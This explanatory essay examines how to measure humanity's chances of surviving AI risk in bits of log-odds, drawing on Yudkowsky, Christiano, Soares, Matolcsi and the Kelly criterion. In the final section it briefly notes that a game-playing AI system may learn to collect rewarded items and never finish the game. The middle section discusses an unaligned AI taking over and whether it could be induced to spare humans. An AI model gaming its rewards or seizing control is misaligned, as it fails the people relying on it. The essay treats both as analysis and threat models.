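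The lock opens only if every digit is right, so the chances of getting each digit right multiply. Some dangers work the same way. Howes starts from a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in which a disaster causes extinction only if it gets through three layers of defence. It has to start, then grow to a global scale, and then kill everyone who is left. The chance of extinction is the product of the disaster's chances of getting through each layer, given that it got through the earlier ones.

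Howes asks whether log-odds suit a product of this kind. If p is the product of the layers' probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

log-odds of p = log p₁ + log p₂ + … − log(1−p).

When p is small, the last term is close to zero, and the log-odds of extinction are almost exactly a sum with one term per layer. If each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, the risk is 0.1%. Halving any one layer's failure rate halves the risk to 0.05% and lowers the log-odds by 1.00 bits. A planner can therefore compare work on prevention with work on food stores for survivors in a single unit. If each layer fails 80% of the time, the risk is 51.2%, and halving one layer's failure rate lowers the log-odds by 1.6 bits. The layers no longer contribute separate amounts, because the effect of improving one now depends on the failure rates of the others.

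The approximation therefore suits someone who thinks extinction is unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks it is likely, but he also believes several things must all go right for humanity to survive, so the same algebra works for him with success in place of extinction. If survival needs three achievements with a 10% chance each, doubling the chance of any one of them adds about one bit to the log-odds of survival.

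Other people think there are several separate ways to survive, whose small chances add. If two independent routes each have a 1% chance, the total is 1.99%. Doubling the chance of one route raises the total to 2.98%, a gain of 0.6 bits. Christiano leans this way, writing that hopes for alignment, like worries about it, "can be disjunctive", meaning that any one of them might be enough. So two people could agree that an advance doubled one plan's chance of working and still count different numbers of bits. Someone who thought survival depended entirely on that plan would count a whole bit, while someone who thought other plans might also work would count less.

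Howes also gives a formula for many sources of risk, each with its own layers, in which the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each source. He doubts that working out the effect of halving one layer would lead to anything useful.

### Not knowing where on the curve one is

So far each person has had a single estimate of how hard the problem is. Most people are less sure than that. Suppose someone has 90% credence that the chance of success is one in a million and 10% credence that it is 20%. Their overall chance is

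0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2.0%.

A project now doubles the odds in both cases. In the hopeless case, the chance rises from one in a million to two in a million. In the hopeful case, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which takes the chance from 20% to 33.3%. The overall chance rises to 3.3%, and the hopeless case contributes only about one part in 15,000 of that increase.

The project added one bit in each case, yet the log-odds of the overall chance rise by only 0.76 bits. Nearly all of the overall chance comes from the hopeful case, where the chance of success is 20%, and at that level doubling the odds doesn't quite double the probability. The discrepancy is tolerable because people who differ only in their credence in the hopeful case will still roughly agree on the project's value. Someone with 1% credence would count 0.74 bits, and someone with 50% would count 0.85.

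A project that helps in only one of the two cases is harder to rate in bits. Suppose a project adds ten bits if the problem is nearly hopeless and none if it is moderately hard. Ten bits multiply the odds by about a thousand, so the chance of success in the nearly hopeless case rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The overall chance rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, a gain of 0.07 bits. A project that adds one bit in the moderately hard case and none in the nearly hopeless one raises the overall figure by 0.76 bits. Anyone who rates a project by the bits it adds therefore has to state the assumptions under which it adds them.

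This affects how to read a very low estimate. One person who puts survival at 0.5% might think it would take a long series of unlikely successes. Another might give a 2.5% chance that the problem is only moderately hard, with a 20% chance of success if so, and regard it as hopeless otherwise. Both estimates have log-odds of −7.6 bits, but the second person should mostly care about work that would help if the problem is moderately hard. Christiano says that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he also thinks that humanity gets "a lot of survival probability from easier worlds".

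Like Yudkowsky, he warns pessimists against assuming that alignment will be easy in one particular respect, since they would probably pick the wrong one. He recommends maximising the log-odds as a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. Both recommendations are compatible with weighting each hopeful case by one's credence in it, as in the sums above.

### Whether anyone's estimates are good enough

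One reader was surprised by Christiano's claim that bits make it easier to talk to people with different views, and asked whether they had ever helped in a conversation he was in. The reader had never seen an argument about the chances of success that was rigorous enough for the arithmetic to be useful. Christiano answered with the invented case of the 20% and 99% risks. The reader said that this explanation and the lock had made the mathematics clearer, but that doesn't show that anybody uses it.

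Yudkowsky has since raised a similar doubt about the habit of asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI destroying humanity. In the exchange posted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says that most people lack the elementary training in forecasting needed to give such a number meaningfully, and that it works socially as a kind of astrological sign. The commenter Orthonormal replied that the habit was a predictable outgrowth of "Death with Dignity", which had described success in terms of remote log-odds.

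The doubt is most serious for pessimists. A person who rounds to the nearest percentage point and says "99% risk" could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.6 bits. The pessimist's entire gain in Christiano's example would fit within that range. For someone who says "20% risk", the same rounding covers only 0.09 bits. When failure is nearly certain, nobody can reliably measure a one-bit improvement by comparing estimates of the total chance of success before and after it.

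One way round this is to estimate the improvement directly. The person in the dark doesn't know the total chance to within a factor of ten million, but does know that learning one digit multiplies it by ten. The commenter who proposed the lock argued that it can be easier to judge how much one piece of evidence should change a probability than to judge the probability itself, because one can leave aside everything else one believes. The commenter suggested that optimists and pessimists might agree in this way that training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers helps, even if the pessimists still expect other problems to kill everyone. Such training spares programmers from specifying by hand what they want.

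But we know how much a digit is worth only because we know that each dial has ten. With a research result, we have nothing to count, so the factor by which it improves the odds is another guess. I think bits are still useful for rough comparisons, such as whether a project is worth closer to three bits or a tenth of one. Such comparisons are enough to choose between some projects, and people can often make them without agreeing on how likely success is.

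It also leaves open how much a bit is worth. Howes wanted a scale on which people should be willing to pay the same for each step, and he wasn't sure that log-odds provided one. He compares halving a risk of extinction from 50% to 25% with halving it from 1% to 0.5%. If survival brings a single fixed reward, the first reduction is worth fifty times as much as the second. If the figures are instead yearly risks that stay the same until extinction, the expected time left is one divided by the yearly risk, so the first reduction adds two years and the second adds a hundred. In both cases, the first reduction is larger in bits, at 1.6 compared with 1.0. Howes ends by wondering whether it is a mistake to look for such a scale, and whether it would be better to keep probabilities and outcomes separate.

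## A project with a million-to-one chance: where to spend effort

Anyone who divides their effort between several projects needs to know how much a bit of log-odds is worth in each. Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue on computer security, which MIRI published, is about a project where a bit is worth almost nothing.

Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, to help a company that has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones". The drones will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling things, so thieves will have a strong motive to trick them. Mr Topaz, the company's head, plans to start thinking about security once he has a working prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worries that somebody might fool the drones into giving away money, he replies that of course nobody is going to program them to do that.

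Coral thinks a man who answers like this is picturing only how the system works when all goes well, and that no outside adviser can make up for that. Amber begs her not to give up, since raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to the people who need the drones. Coral answers that effort multiplies odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000:1 and thinks a few very tactful tips might bring them to 200,000:1. She recommends triage, which means giving up on what nobody can save. She says that if the project had a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

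| | Topaz's company | A project that starts at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success, before and after | 1:1,000,000, then 1:200,000 | 3:17, then 15:17 |
| Gain in log-odds (bits) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Chance of success, before and after | 0.0001%, then 0.0005% | 15%, then 46.9% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.0004 | 31.9 |

Multiplying the odds of success by five adds about 80,000 times as much probability to the project that starts at 15% as to the one that starts at one in a million. If the two successes would be equally valuable and the tips for Topaz take an hour, Coral should be willing to spend up to 80,000 hours, or forty years of full-time work, on the same improvement to the 15% project.

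Amber's ten percentage points are also much harder to gain than they sound. Topaz's odds would have to rise about 111,000-fold, or 16.8 bits, to go from a million to one against to a 10% chance. Coral would need about seven rounds of advice, each as effective as the first. The project that starts at 15% needs less than one bit to gain ten points.

Coral doesn't derive her million-to-one estimate from anything. One reader asked whether she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once, and pointed to PayPal, which owed much of its success to fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. If there is a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged Topaz and his company is really at 15%, her tips add about 0.3 percentage points, and the better project is ahead by a factor of 100. That still favours triage, but spending an hour with Topaz no longer seems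 absurd.

In the end Coral goes to see him. She says trying is easy and adds, "I'm a character in a dialogue, so my opportunity costs are low". This is consistent with her advice, because her tips do improve his chances and the only argument against giving them was that she could do more good elsewhere with the time.

### What a bit is worth along the curve

The slope of the logistic curve gives the value of a small gain at any starting point. Differentiating the curve's formula, p = 1/(1 + 2^(−L)), gives

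dp/dL = ln 2 × 2^(−L) / (1 + 2^(−L))².

The fraction is the product of 1/(1 + 2^(−L)), which is p, and 2^(−L)/(1 + 2^(−L)), which is 1−p. So

dp/dL = ln 2 × p(1−p).

A tenth of a bit therefore adds about a tenth of this amount. The rate per bit is 0.00007 percentage points when the chance of success is one in a million, 8.8 at 15%, 17.3 at 50% and 0.7 at 99%. Projects that will almost certainly succeed anyway therefore also rank near the bottom, as in medical triage, where doctors give priority to patients whose lives depend on treatment.

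For a large gain the slope changes along the way, and it is safer to use the exact formula. Multiplying the odds by k adds

(k−1) × p(1−p) / (1 + (k−1)p).

With k = 5 and p = 15%, this gives the 31.9 points in the table. A fivefold improvement in the odds can add at most 38 points, by raising a project's chance of success from 31% to 69%.

Suppose Coral can add one bit a week to either company, and the two would do equal good if they succeeded. If her goal is to maximise total bits, she has no reason to prefer one to the other. If she wants as many successes as possible on average, she should add up the chances of success instead. She would then work on the company with the better odds for more than twenty weeks before switching to Topaz, by which time the first company's chance of failure would be about one in a million. In practice, bits would get harder to add long before that, so she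 would switch sooner.

Counting bits can also hide the benefit of concentrating effort. Suppose two separate projects each start with a one-in-a-million chance, and an adviser has ten bits to divide between them. Five bits each would raise both chances to about 32 in a million, for a total of 64 in a million. Putting all ten into one project would raise its chance to about 1,000 in a million, roughly sixteen times that total, because each doubling builds on the last. On the lower half of the curve, spreading effort evenly over several long shots is usually a bad plan unless the first few bits on each take much less effort than the rest.

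Within a single project, the plan that adds the most bits is still the one with the highest chance of success.

### Triage when there is only one planet

In 2022 Yudkowsky placed humanity at the same flat end of the curve as Topaz and advised people to keep earning bits there. Coral's advice looks like the opposite because effort can go to another drone project instead. When Amber protests that poor countries need secure drones, Coral replies that they will then need drones from a project that Topaz doesn't lead. People who want humanity to survive can't switch to another planet with a 15% chance of survival, but they can give up on a hopeless scheme for saving this one, and should judge each scheme by how much it adds to the overall chance of survival. The two pieces of advice agree about effort that will go towards survival in any case.

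Log-odds and expected value can lead to different answers about how much effort should go towards survival at all, because people also care about malaria, their families and their own rest. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky bases his own effort on the slope of the curve, meaning how much each extra bit of log-odds raises the probability of survival. He says he fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree, and now tries a little less hard, because a time when the curve looks steep is more important than one when it looks flat. At 50%, one more bit adds 16.7 percentage points. At 0.5%, the figure that a reporter later remembered him giving, it adds about 0.5, roughly 34 times less. So he seems to use bits to decide what to work on and the slope to decide how hard to work. Someone who took the dignity points literally would ignore the slope and work equally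 hard in both situations.

His remark about important times is true only in a limited sense. He was right to work harder when he believed that survival was a coin toss. Later, only his estimate of the odds changed. Bits earned early and late count towards the same final odds, so if those odds turn out to be terrible, the early bits did no more for the chance of survival than the late ones.

The slope also bears on whether estimates of the risk matter. The post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that priorities depend little on where the risk of an AI catastrophe lies between 1% and 99%. One reader, who sets priorities professionally, would rather have reliable estimates than billions of dollars for reducing risk, because companies and governments need such estimates to decide how much danger to accept in a race. The post's author replied that knowing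 how far one can change the risk is more useful, and that cutting it from 10% to 1% makes the future ten times more valuable in expectation, as does cutting it from 99% to 90%.

That is correct only for the cut from 99% to 90%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The other cut raises it from 90% to 99%, a relative gain of only a tenth. The conclusion still holds for this pair, because each cut adds nine percentage points and 3.46 bits. It fails in the middle of the range, where the same 3.46 bits would add 42 points starting from a 50% risk. Between 1% and 50%, the value of a small gain in log-odds varies by a factor of about 25. That is enough to change how much money a cause should get, though it is tiny compared with the gap between Coral's two projects.

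### An outcome settled by a factor of 2^75

Nate Soares once suggested a figure for humanity's chances that is much lower than Topaz's. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposed that if humanity ever builds an AI that does what people want, it should use some of its wealth to simulate civilisations like ours and reward the simulated AIs that spare their humans. A hostile AI in our world would then have a reason to spare us, because it couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation. The plan requires humanity to succeed in a reasonable share of possible worlds, since only those worlds could run the simulations and give the rewards.

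Soares doubted that surviving worlds would be common enough to help the doomed ones. He thought the outcome was probably "grossly overdetermined", meaning that small accidents could not change it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every quantum chance event splits the world into branches. If a doomed world needed 75 even-odds events to go its way, only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10²², survives. Soares calculated that the survivors could hardly afford to buy one star for the losers.

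Matolcsi then asked why, if Soares believed this, he worked on AI safety instead of earning money to donate to charities that distribute malaria bed nets. If the chance of survival is one in 2^75, one extra bit raises it by about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is a five-trillionth of a life, and a single bed net can do far more good. The comparison leaves out future generations. Matolcsi granted that, with stakes that large, reducing the risk by even one in 2^62 might be worth a year's work, but at one in 2^100 he would choose to fight malaria.

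Soares replied that Matolcsi was confusing two probabilities. The share of branches that survive might be close to zero or close to one, and people may not know which. Nobody knows, for instance, how the public will respond to argument or how sensibly governments will act if opinion shifts. He asked whether someone in a deterministic universe, unsure whether that universe would survive, should give up just because the answer was already fixed.

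Someone can be unsure about an outcome that their effort would barely affect. Suppose they give equal credence to two worlds, one where the odds are 2^75 to 1 in favour of survival and one where they are 2^75 to 1 against. Their overall chance of survival is 50%, but adding one bit of log-odds in both worlds, which doubles the odds in each, would add almost nothing to it. The slope of the probability curve at 50% would overstate the benefit, because it applies to a single world with even odds.

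Soares could say that an outcome can depend on people's choices even if accidents couldn't change it. For example, if all nine members of a committee have made up their minds, the vote may be certain to go five to four, but any one of the five could reverse the result by deciding differently. Matolcsi's answer to this kind of defence was that chance events decades ago determined which people were born. So if all the quantum accidents of the last fifty years could change the chance of success by no more than one part in 2^75, the life's work of any one of those people couldn't change it by more than that either.

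Another commenter applied the same argument to a shorter period. Suppose that Soares's whole career lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. About ten quantum coincidences might spare him an illness and give him an extra week of work, which would lower the risk by roughly one in ten trillion. Only about one branch in a thousand would contain those coincidences, but the resulting share of surviving branches is still millions of times larger than one in 2^75. The commenter admitted the argument was untidy, because it averages over different views of how useful Soares's work is, while the original claim was about branches of one actual world.

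Soares conceded that he had chosen 75 as the point at which survivors could no longer afford a star, not as an estimate of humanity's present chances. He thought 75 would very likely be enough if the coincidences could start fifty years ago. His best guess was that a doomed Earth starting from today would need more, but he had not thought about it in detail. He also agreed that his choices matter because of the worlds where they affect survival.

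That last concession answers the question about bed nets. Suppose Soares gives 1% credence to a world where survival has a 50% chance, and thinks the outcome is settled otherwise. Work that adds a thousandth of a bit then saves about 14,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation. If his credence is one in a billion, the same work saves about a thousandth of a person. Whether he should work on AI safety therefore depends mostly on his credence in a close outcome and how much his work would add there. The number of branches that survive in the hopeless worlds hardly matters.

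Matolcsi considered another reply Soares might make. People in other worlds face the same evidence and reason in similar ways, so their choices are correlated with his. Even if the fate of his own world is settled, by deciding to work he is in effect deciding for everyone like him, including people whose worlds could still go either way. Matolcsi thought Soares couldn't use this reply consistently, because when discussing payments to hostile AIs, Soares had denied that people in doomed worlds could claim much credit for what their luckier counterparts did. He had compared them to a child who takes credit for a fireman's rescue.

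The appeal to correlation wouldn't help much in any case. If one world in a million is close, a shared decision to work on survival does good in that one world, while a shared decision to buy bed nets saves lives in all million. The comparison is the same for one person who thinks their own world has a one-in-a-million chance of being close. Correlation makes a difference only to someone who knows that their own world is settled and who cares about strangers in other worlds as much as about the children bed nets would protect.

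### Aiming at the cases that could go either way

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended concentrating on futures where humanity only just survives or only just fails. Work on AI safety matters most when the outcome is close, just as a vote matters most in a close election. The commenter made an exception for personal plans, such as saving for retirement or having children, which should depend on how likely each future is.

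This is good advice as long as one also asks how probable the close cases are. The value of a bit in any scenario is the probability of success it adds there, multiplied by one's credence in that scenario. Here is an invented example.

| Scenario | Credence | Chance of survival | Points added by one bit | Points multiplied by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly lost | 90% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
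| Could go either way | 2% | 50% | 16.7 | 0.33 |
| Almost certainly safe | 8% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The close scenario has only 2% of the credence but supplies nearly four fifths of the benefit. But if the chance of survival in the bleak scenario were 1% instead of 0.1%, one bit of log-odds there would add 0.98 percentage points, or 0.88 after multiplying by the credence. That bit would then be worth more than twice as much as one in the close scenario, and a planner who had thought only about close calls would be preparing for the wrong scenario.

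Close scenarios may also differ from the average in ways that affect what to do. One reader of *Which World Gets Saved*, a 2018 essay by Philip Trammell, suggested that alignment research matters most where the problem is neither very easy nor very hard. In such a world, some developers would build dangerous systems unless someone gave them a solution and persuaded them to use it, so the research is worth more alongside efforts to spread caution among developers. Another reader observed that if a defence against bioterrorism prevents extinction, the world must contain people willing and able to cause it. They might try again with another technology, which favours defences that don't depend on which weapon is used.

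Trammell himself worried that a world that needed saving may be worth less than the average world. Perhaps human violence will keep declining, or perhaps some of it is permanent and will keep breaking out in wars and torture. An asteroid would strike either kind of world, but work to prevent nuclear war would mostly save the violent kind. So even if the future is good on average, the futures that a project saves may not be. A third reader found something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's contribution is decisive. Another, who often reasoned in Trammell's way about new technologies, wasn't sure that doing so had ever led to a useful conclusion.

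## A gamble over survival chances: whether log-odds can be averaged

Ranking plans by their average log-odds can give a different order from ranking them by probability when a plan is a gamble over several chances of success. A commenter on the 2022 post, apparently the researcher Jessica Taylor, called the log-odds objective interesting but, for this reason, incoherent.

In her example, humanity can either have a flat 0.5% chance of survival or toss a fair coin that leaves it with a 1% chance on heads and 0.1% on tails. The toss gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should choose it. But in log-odds, 1% is −6.63 bits and 0.1% is −9.96 bits, which average −8.30 bits. That is equivalent to a flat chance of about 0.32%, so by this measure the toss is worse than the flat 0.5%.

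| | Flat chance | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of survival | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| Log-odds of the overall chance (bits) | −7.64 | −7.50 |
| Average log-odds once the coin has landed (bits) | −7.64 | −8.30 |

Someone who converts the overall chance of survival to log-odds before the coin lands therefore chooses the toss, while someone who works out the log-odds for each result and then averages them chooses the flat chance. They choose differently even though they agree about the coin and about the chance of survival after each result.

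The average is low because averaging log-odds gives the geometric mean of the odds, which here is the square root of (1/999 × 1/99), or about 1/314. The geometric mean of two unequal positive numbers is always below their ordinary average, and the gap widens as the numbers move apart.

Another reader remarked that people measure their wealth in dollars without caring equally about every dollar. Similarly, Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits, but his definition doesn't require anyone to average bits over a gamble. It is easy to do so anyway, for example by rating a risky project as "an even chance of three bits, so worth one and a half".

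Averaging log-odds can misdirect effort. If someone has 90% credence that the chance of survival is one in a million and 10% credence that it is 20%, a bit of log-odds added only in the first case counts nine times as much as a bit added only in the second, even though it barely raises the overall chance of survival.

### Which axiom fails

The coherence axioms apply to gambles over final outcomes, here survival and extinction. They rest on the assumption that only the overall probability of each outcome matters, however many steps the gamble has. On that assumption, the coin toss and a flat 0.55% chance are the same gamble, but someone who averages the log-odds of survival across the two results of the toss treats them as different.

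If that person also accepts the assumption, their preferences violate transitivity. They prefer a flat 0.55% to a flat 0.5%, and a flat 0.5% to the toss, but they consider the toss as good as a flat 0.55%. A trader could exploit this by charging them to exchange the toss for a flat 0.5%, then charging them again to exchange that for a flat 0.55%, which the trader supplies by tossing a coin and hiding the result.

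They could avoid this problem by treating each chance of survival as a prize itself, with a utility equal to its log-odds. Averaging log-odds would then be ordinary expected utility and would satisfy independence. But as a participant in another online discussion of the axioms pointed out, an agent's state of knowledge can't count as part of the outcome in expected utility theory. A person who values the estimate itself is also no longer aiming at survival.

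Some people reject the axioms deliberately. Scott Garrabrant's theory of "geometric rationality" sometimes recommends choosing at random between two options, even when either is available for certain. A parent with one ticket and two children might do this to be fair. Garrabrant accepts that this violates the independence axiom, which forbids strictly preferring a lottery to both of the options in it. A December 2025 post, *unpacking geometric rationality*, rebuilds the theory in smaller steps.

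This defence doesn't help much with the coin example. Averaging log-odds never ranks a toss above both of its results. Here the average corresponds to a 0.32% chance of survival, which lies between 0.1% and 1%. Fairness also requires more than one party, and there is only one humanity if we ignore other worlds.

### Paying not to know

Suppose that humanity has chosen the toss and the coin has landed, but nobody has looked at it. The overall chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits. After someone looks, the log-odds will be either −6.63 or −9.96 bits, which average −8.30. Looking therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.80 bits on average, although it doesn't change the coin or anything else that affects survival.

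Someone who maximises average log-odds would keep the coin covered even if doing so cut the chance of survival by roughly two fifths, from 0.55% to about 0.32%.

Someone who maximises average log-odds could also refuse information that would help. Suppose knowing the result of the coin flip would let people adapt their plans and gain half a bit of log-odds whichever way it landed. The overall chance of survival would rise from 0.55% to 0.77%. But the average log-odds after looking would be −7.80, below the −7.50 without looking, so this person would keep the coin covered. In practice, looking at the coin might mean running an experiment to test whether a safety technique works.

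People who maximise the probability of success never have a reason to give anything up to avoid information. If they look at the coin and keep the same plan, their estimate still averages 0.55%. If the result lets them choose a better plan, the average goes up. Free information can therefore help them but not hurt them, unless looking has side effects.

The original comment explained the aversion to information by saying that the logarithm is convex. It is in fact concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so the average of its values at two points lies below its value at their midpoint. The comment also used the logarithm of the probability, which is concave everywhere. Log-odds behave differently, as their second derivative shows:

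L″(p) = (2p−1) / (ln 2 × p²(1−p)²).

This is negative below 50% and positive above it, so spreading out the possible chances lowers the average log-odds if they all stay below 50% and raises it if they all stay above.

An optimist who maximises average log-odds makes the opposite mistake. A coin toss between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 99.45%, but its average log-odds are +8.30 bits, compared with +7.64 for a fixed 99.5% chance. The optimist would therefore choose the toss and accept a lower chance of survival. They would also give something up to see how the coin landed, even when the result was of no use to them.

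### When the chance might fall to zero

If success is impossible, its log-odds are minus infinity. So any plan with some chance of making survival strictly impossible has average log-odds of minus infinity, unless it might also make survival certain. Certainty has log-odds of plus infinity, and an average that includes both infinities is undefined.

A plan might have a 99% chance of raising humanity's survival prospects to 90% and a 1% chance of reducing them to exactly zero. Its overall chance of survival is 89.1%, but ranking by average log-odds places it below a fixed chance of one in a billion. It also ties with every other plan that carries some risk of zero, including far worse ones. This ranking violates continuity, since no risk of the worst result is small enough to accept.

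Some people who favour geometric averaging see this as an advantage, because it can represent an outcome they want to avoid no matter what. But every serious plan for survival carries some risk of such an outcome, and so does doing nothing.

Replacing the zero with a very small number doesn't solve the problem. If the bad result leaves a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of survival, the plan has the same average log-odds as a flat 47% chance, but if it leaves 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the equivalent flat chance falls to just under one in a billion. Nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the difference has no practical effect on survival.

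If we look far enough ahead, the average log-odds is undefined for every plan. Humanity will eventually survive the danger or die, and anyone who then knows the result will put the chance of survival at 1 or 0. Those probabilities have log-odds of plus and minus infinity, which can't be averaged. Anyone who averages log-odds therefore has to stop at some earlier date, and the choice of date can change which plan wins. If they evaluate every plan at the moment of choice, with all the uncertainty included, they are back to maximising the probability of survival, as the person who raised the objection acknowledged.

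### Staking a fraction of one's money

Yudkowsky, who appears to have written the main reply, defended log-odds as a short-term guide. He compared playing for log-odds when the chances are low to staking only a fraction of one's money on each bet. He argued that playing for log-odds makes sense for someone who expects many later chances to gain log-odds, few later chances to gain a lump of probability, and diminishing returns if the gains continue long enough. Under equivalent conditions for money, he would refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy.

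The theory behind this comes from John Kelly of Bell Labs, who in 1956 derived a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet. According to *Rational Gambling* in Communications of the ACM, a gambler should stake a fraction 2q−1 of their capital on an even-money bet with a probability q of winning. This is 10% of their capital if the probability is 55%, and 2% if it is Yudkowsky's 51%.

Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's money. Thorp (2006) describes learning of it from Claude Shannon in 1960 and using it at the blackjack table, generally with somewhat smaller stakes than the simple formula gives. If the gambler stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies their money by 1+f and a loss multiplies it by 1−f. The expected change in the logarithm is

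q log(1+f) + (1−q) log(1−f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1+f) = (1−q)/(1−f), so f = 2q−1.

Staking everything on every favourable bet gives a higher expected sum. According to *The Kelly Criterion*, that sum is (2q)ⁿ times the starting money after n bets. The table compares several stakes for a gambler who starts with $100 and makes 1,000 bets, each with a 51% chance of winning. The typical result assumes exactly 510 wins.

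| Stake on each bet | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $149 | $122 |
| 4% | $222 | $100 |
| 10% | $737 | $5 |
| 100% | about $40 billion | $0 |

The $40 billion comes entirely from the chance of winning 1,000 times in a row, which is less than one in 10²⁹². A gambler who stakes 10% each time also typically loses nearly everything, although every bet is in their favour.

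With Kelly's rule, the gambler can ignore the future when choosing each stake. The logarithm of their final wealth is a sum with one term per bet, so they can maximise the expected value of each term separately, even if the probability of winning changes from bet to bet. Yudkowsky wanted a similar rule for survival that people could follow from day to day while still serving the long-term goal. He said an emotional attitude often helps by turning the right long-term policy into a short-term reward. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote. In the short term, he said, one collects dignity, at least until humanity is off the flat left end of the curve. One reader found this explanation so clarifying that they wanted it in the post.

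### How much depends on diminishing returns

A long series of bets isn't enough to justify Kelly's rule. In *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Garrett began the discussion believing that the rule would emerge in any finite series, but changed his mind. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake the maximum every time, however many bets remain. Garrett and his discussion partners concluded that the rule could still be justified if utility has an upper limit, or if the gambler cares about not going broke, or about ending up richer than others, for its own sake.

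*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* goes further and argues that following the rule amounts to having a logarithmic utility for money. The usual derivation assumes that the share of wins will match their probability. In the essay's example, a player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin 100 times, and each winning stake triples. If the player plans for exactly 50 heads, the best stake is a quarter of their money on each toss, which would leave them with about $36,000. But that plan ignores the rare, extremely lucky runs, which are the outcomes that someone who values every dollar equally is hoping for.

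Gains in the chance of survival are limited, because no probability can exceed 100%. But this limit affects a decision only if the chance of survival might come close to it. Suppose the chance would be 0.1% if nobody did anything more, and people will later add some number of bits without risk. Today they can take a version of Yudkowsky's bet, with a 51% chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 49% chance of making extinction certain.

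| Safe bits still to come | Chance without the bet | Chance with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | 0.102% |
| 2 | 0.399% | 0.405% |
| 5 | 3.10% | 3.07% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 34.3% |

With ten bits to come, the bet is terrible, because it risks a good chance of survival for a doubling of the odds that would add only 17 percentage points. With two or none, it helps slightly. If the final odds without the bet would be o, the bet raises the chance of survival when

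0.51 × 2o/(1+2o) > o/(1+o),

which simplifies to o < 1/49, or a final chance below 2%. Someone who averaged log-odds would refuse the bet in every row, because it might reduce the chance to zero. That is the right answer in the last two rows and the wrong one in the first two.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who expected a few projects to add a few bits each before humanity went extinct. If the final chance of survival is 0.5% in every scenario, the bet raises it to 0.51%, and the comparison with Kelly gives no reason to refuse. But if the 0.5% comes from a 1% chance of a favourable surprise that would raise survival to 50%, the bet cuts the overall chance to 0.34%. His advice to be ready for a surprise therefore fits the Kelly comparison better than his overall forecast does. He also had moral reasons, independent of this arithmetic, to refuse desperate gambles.

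His condition about lumps of probability matters too. A gambler who is about to inherit a million dollars can risk their last $100, because losing it won't stop them betting later. Similarly, if a treaty next year might save humanity regardless of the state of alignment research, a setback in that research today would do less lasting damage, so people could take more risks in it. That wouldn't justify a gamble that might also make the treaty impossible.

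### What a calibrated person can expect

A commenter objected that someone who really expected to keep gaining log-odds ought to raise their estimate immediately. The principle behind this is called conservation of expected evidence. If S is survival and E is a piece of news that may or may not arrive, then

P(S) = P(E) × P(S given E) + P(not E) × P(S given not E).

Today's estimate is therefore the average of the estimates one might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each is. A person can expect a particular experiment to succeed, but shouldn't expect their estimate of survival to rise on average, because any rise they expect should already be included in today's estimate.

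Averaging log-odds works even less well for a pessimist. Suppose a researcher puts survival at 0.1% and plans an experiment that has a 10% chance of raising this estimate to 0.55% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.05%. The average estimate is still 0.1%, but the average log-odds fall from −9.96 bits to −10.62, so the researcher should expect to lose about 0.65 bits by running the experiment.

A well-calibrated pessimist should expect their log-odds to fall whenever the news is informative and their estimate will stay below 50% whatever happens, with frequent small disappointments and rare large pieces of good news. A small chance of news that made survival almost certain could reverse this expected fall. Rewarding researchers for the yearly change in their log-odds would be a mistake, since those who ran no experiments would tend to score best.

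The objection also applies to the person with ten safe bits still to come. If they are sure of those bits, they should already put the chance of survival at 50.6%, and 0.1% is only the chance if everyone stopped work. The commenter wondered whether someone reasoning from physical causes might miss this correction, since it rests on an abstract argument about their own future beliefs.

One consistent way to count bits is to compare the chance of survival with a project and without it, using the same information for both. A project can be worth one bit in this sense even if everyone expected it and nobody changes their estimate when it succeeds. Such figures can all be positive without violating conservation of expected evidence, because they compare two courses of action rather than forecast how anyone's opinion will change.

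Counted this way, log-odds can serve as a heuristic for improving a plan one step at a time. A commenter compared this use to WalkSAT, an algorithm that searches for values satisfying a long list of constraints. WalkSAT changes one value at a time, usually to reduce the number of violated constraints, even though only a solution with no violations is useful. Similarly, programmers train game-playing AI systems by rewarding them for clearing levels or collecting key items before they can win the whole game.

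Both techniques can fail if the programmer forgets the real goal. A search that only reduces the number of violations can get stuck where any single change would add more, so WalkSAT also makes some random moves. A game-playing system may learn to collect items and never finish the game. For survival, the corresponding safeguard is to check how any large or irreversible gamble affects the overall probability of surviving, taking later opportunities into account.

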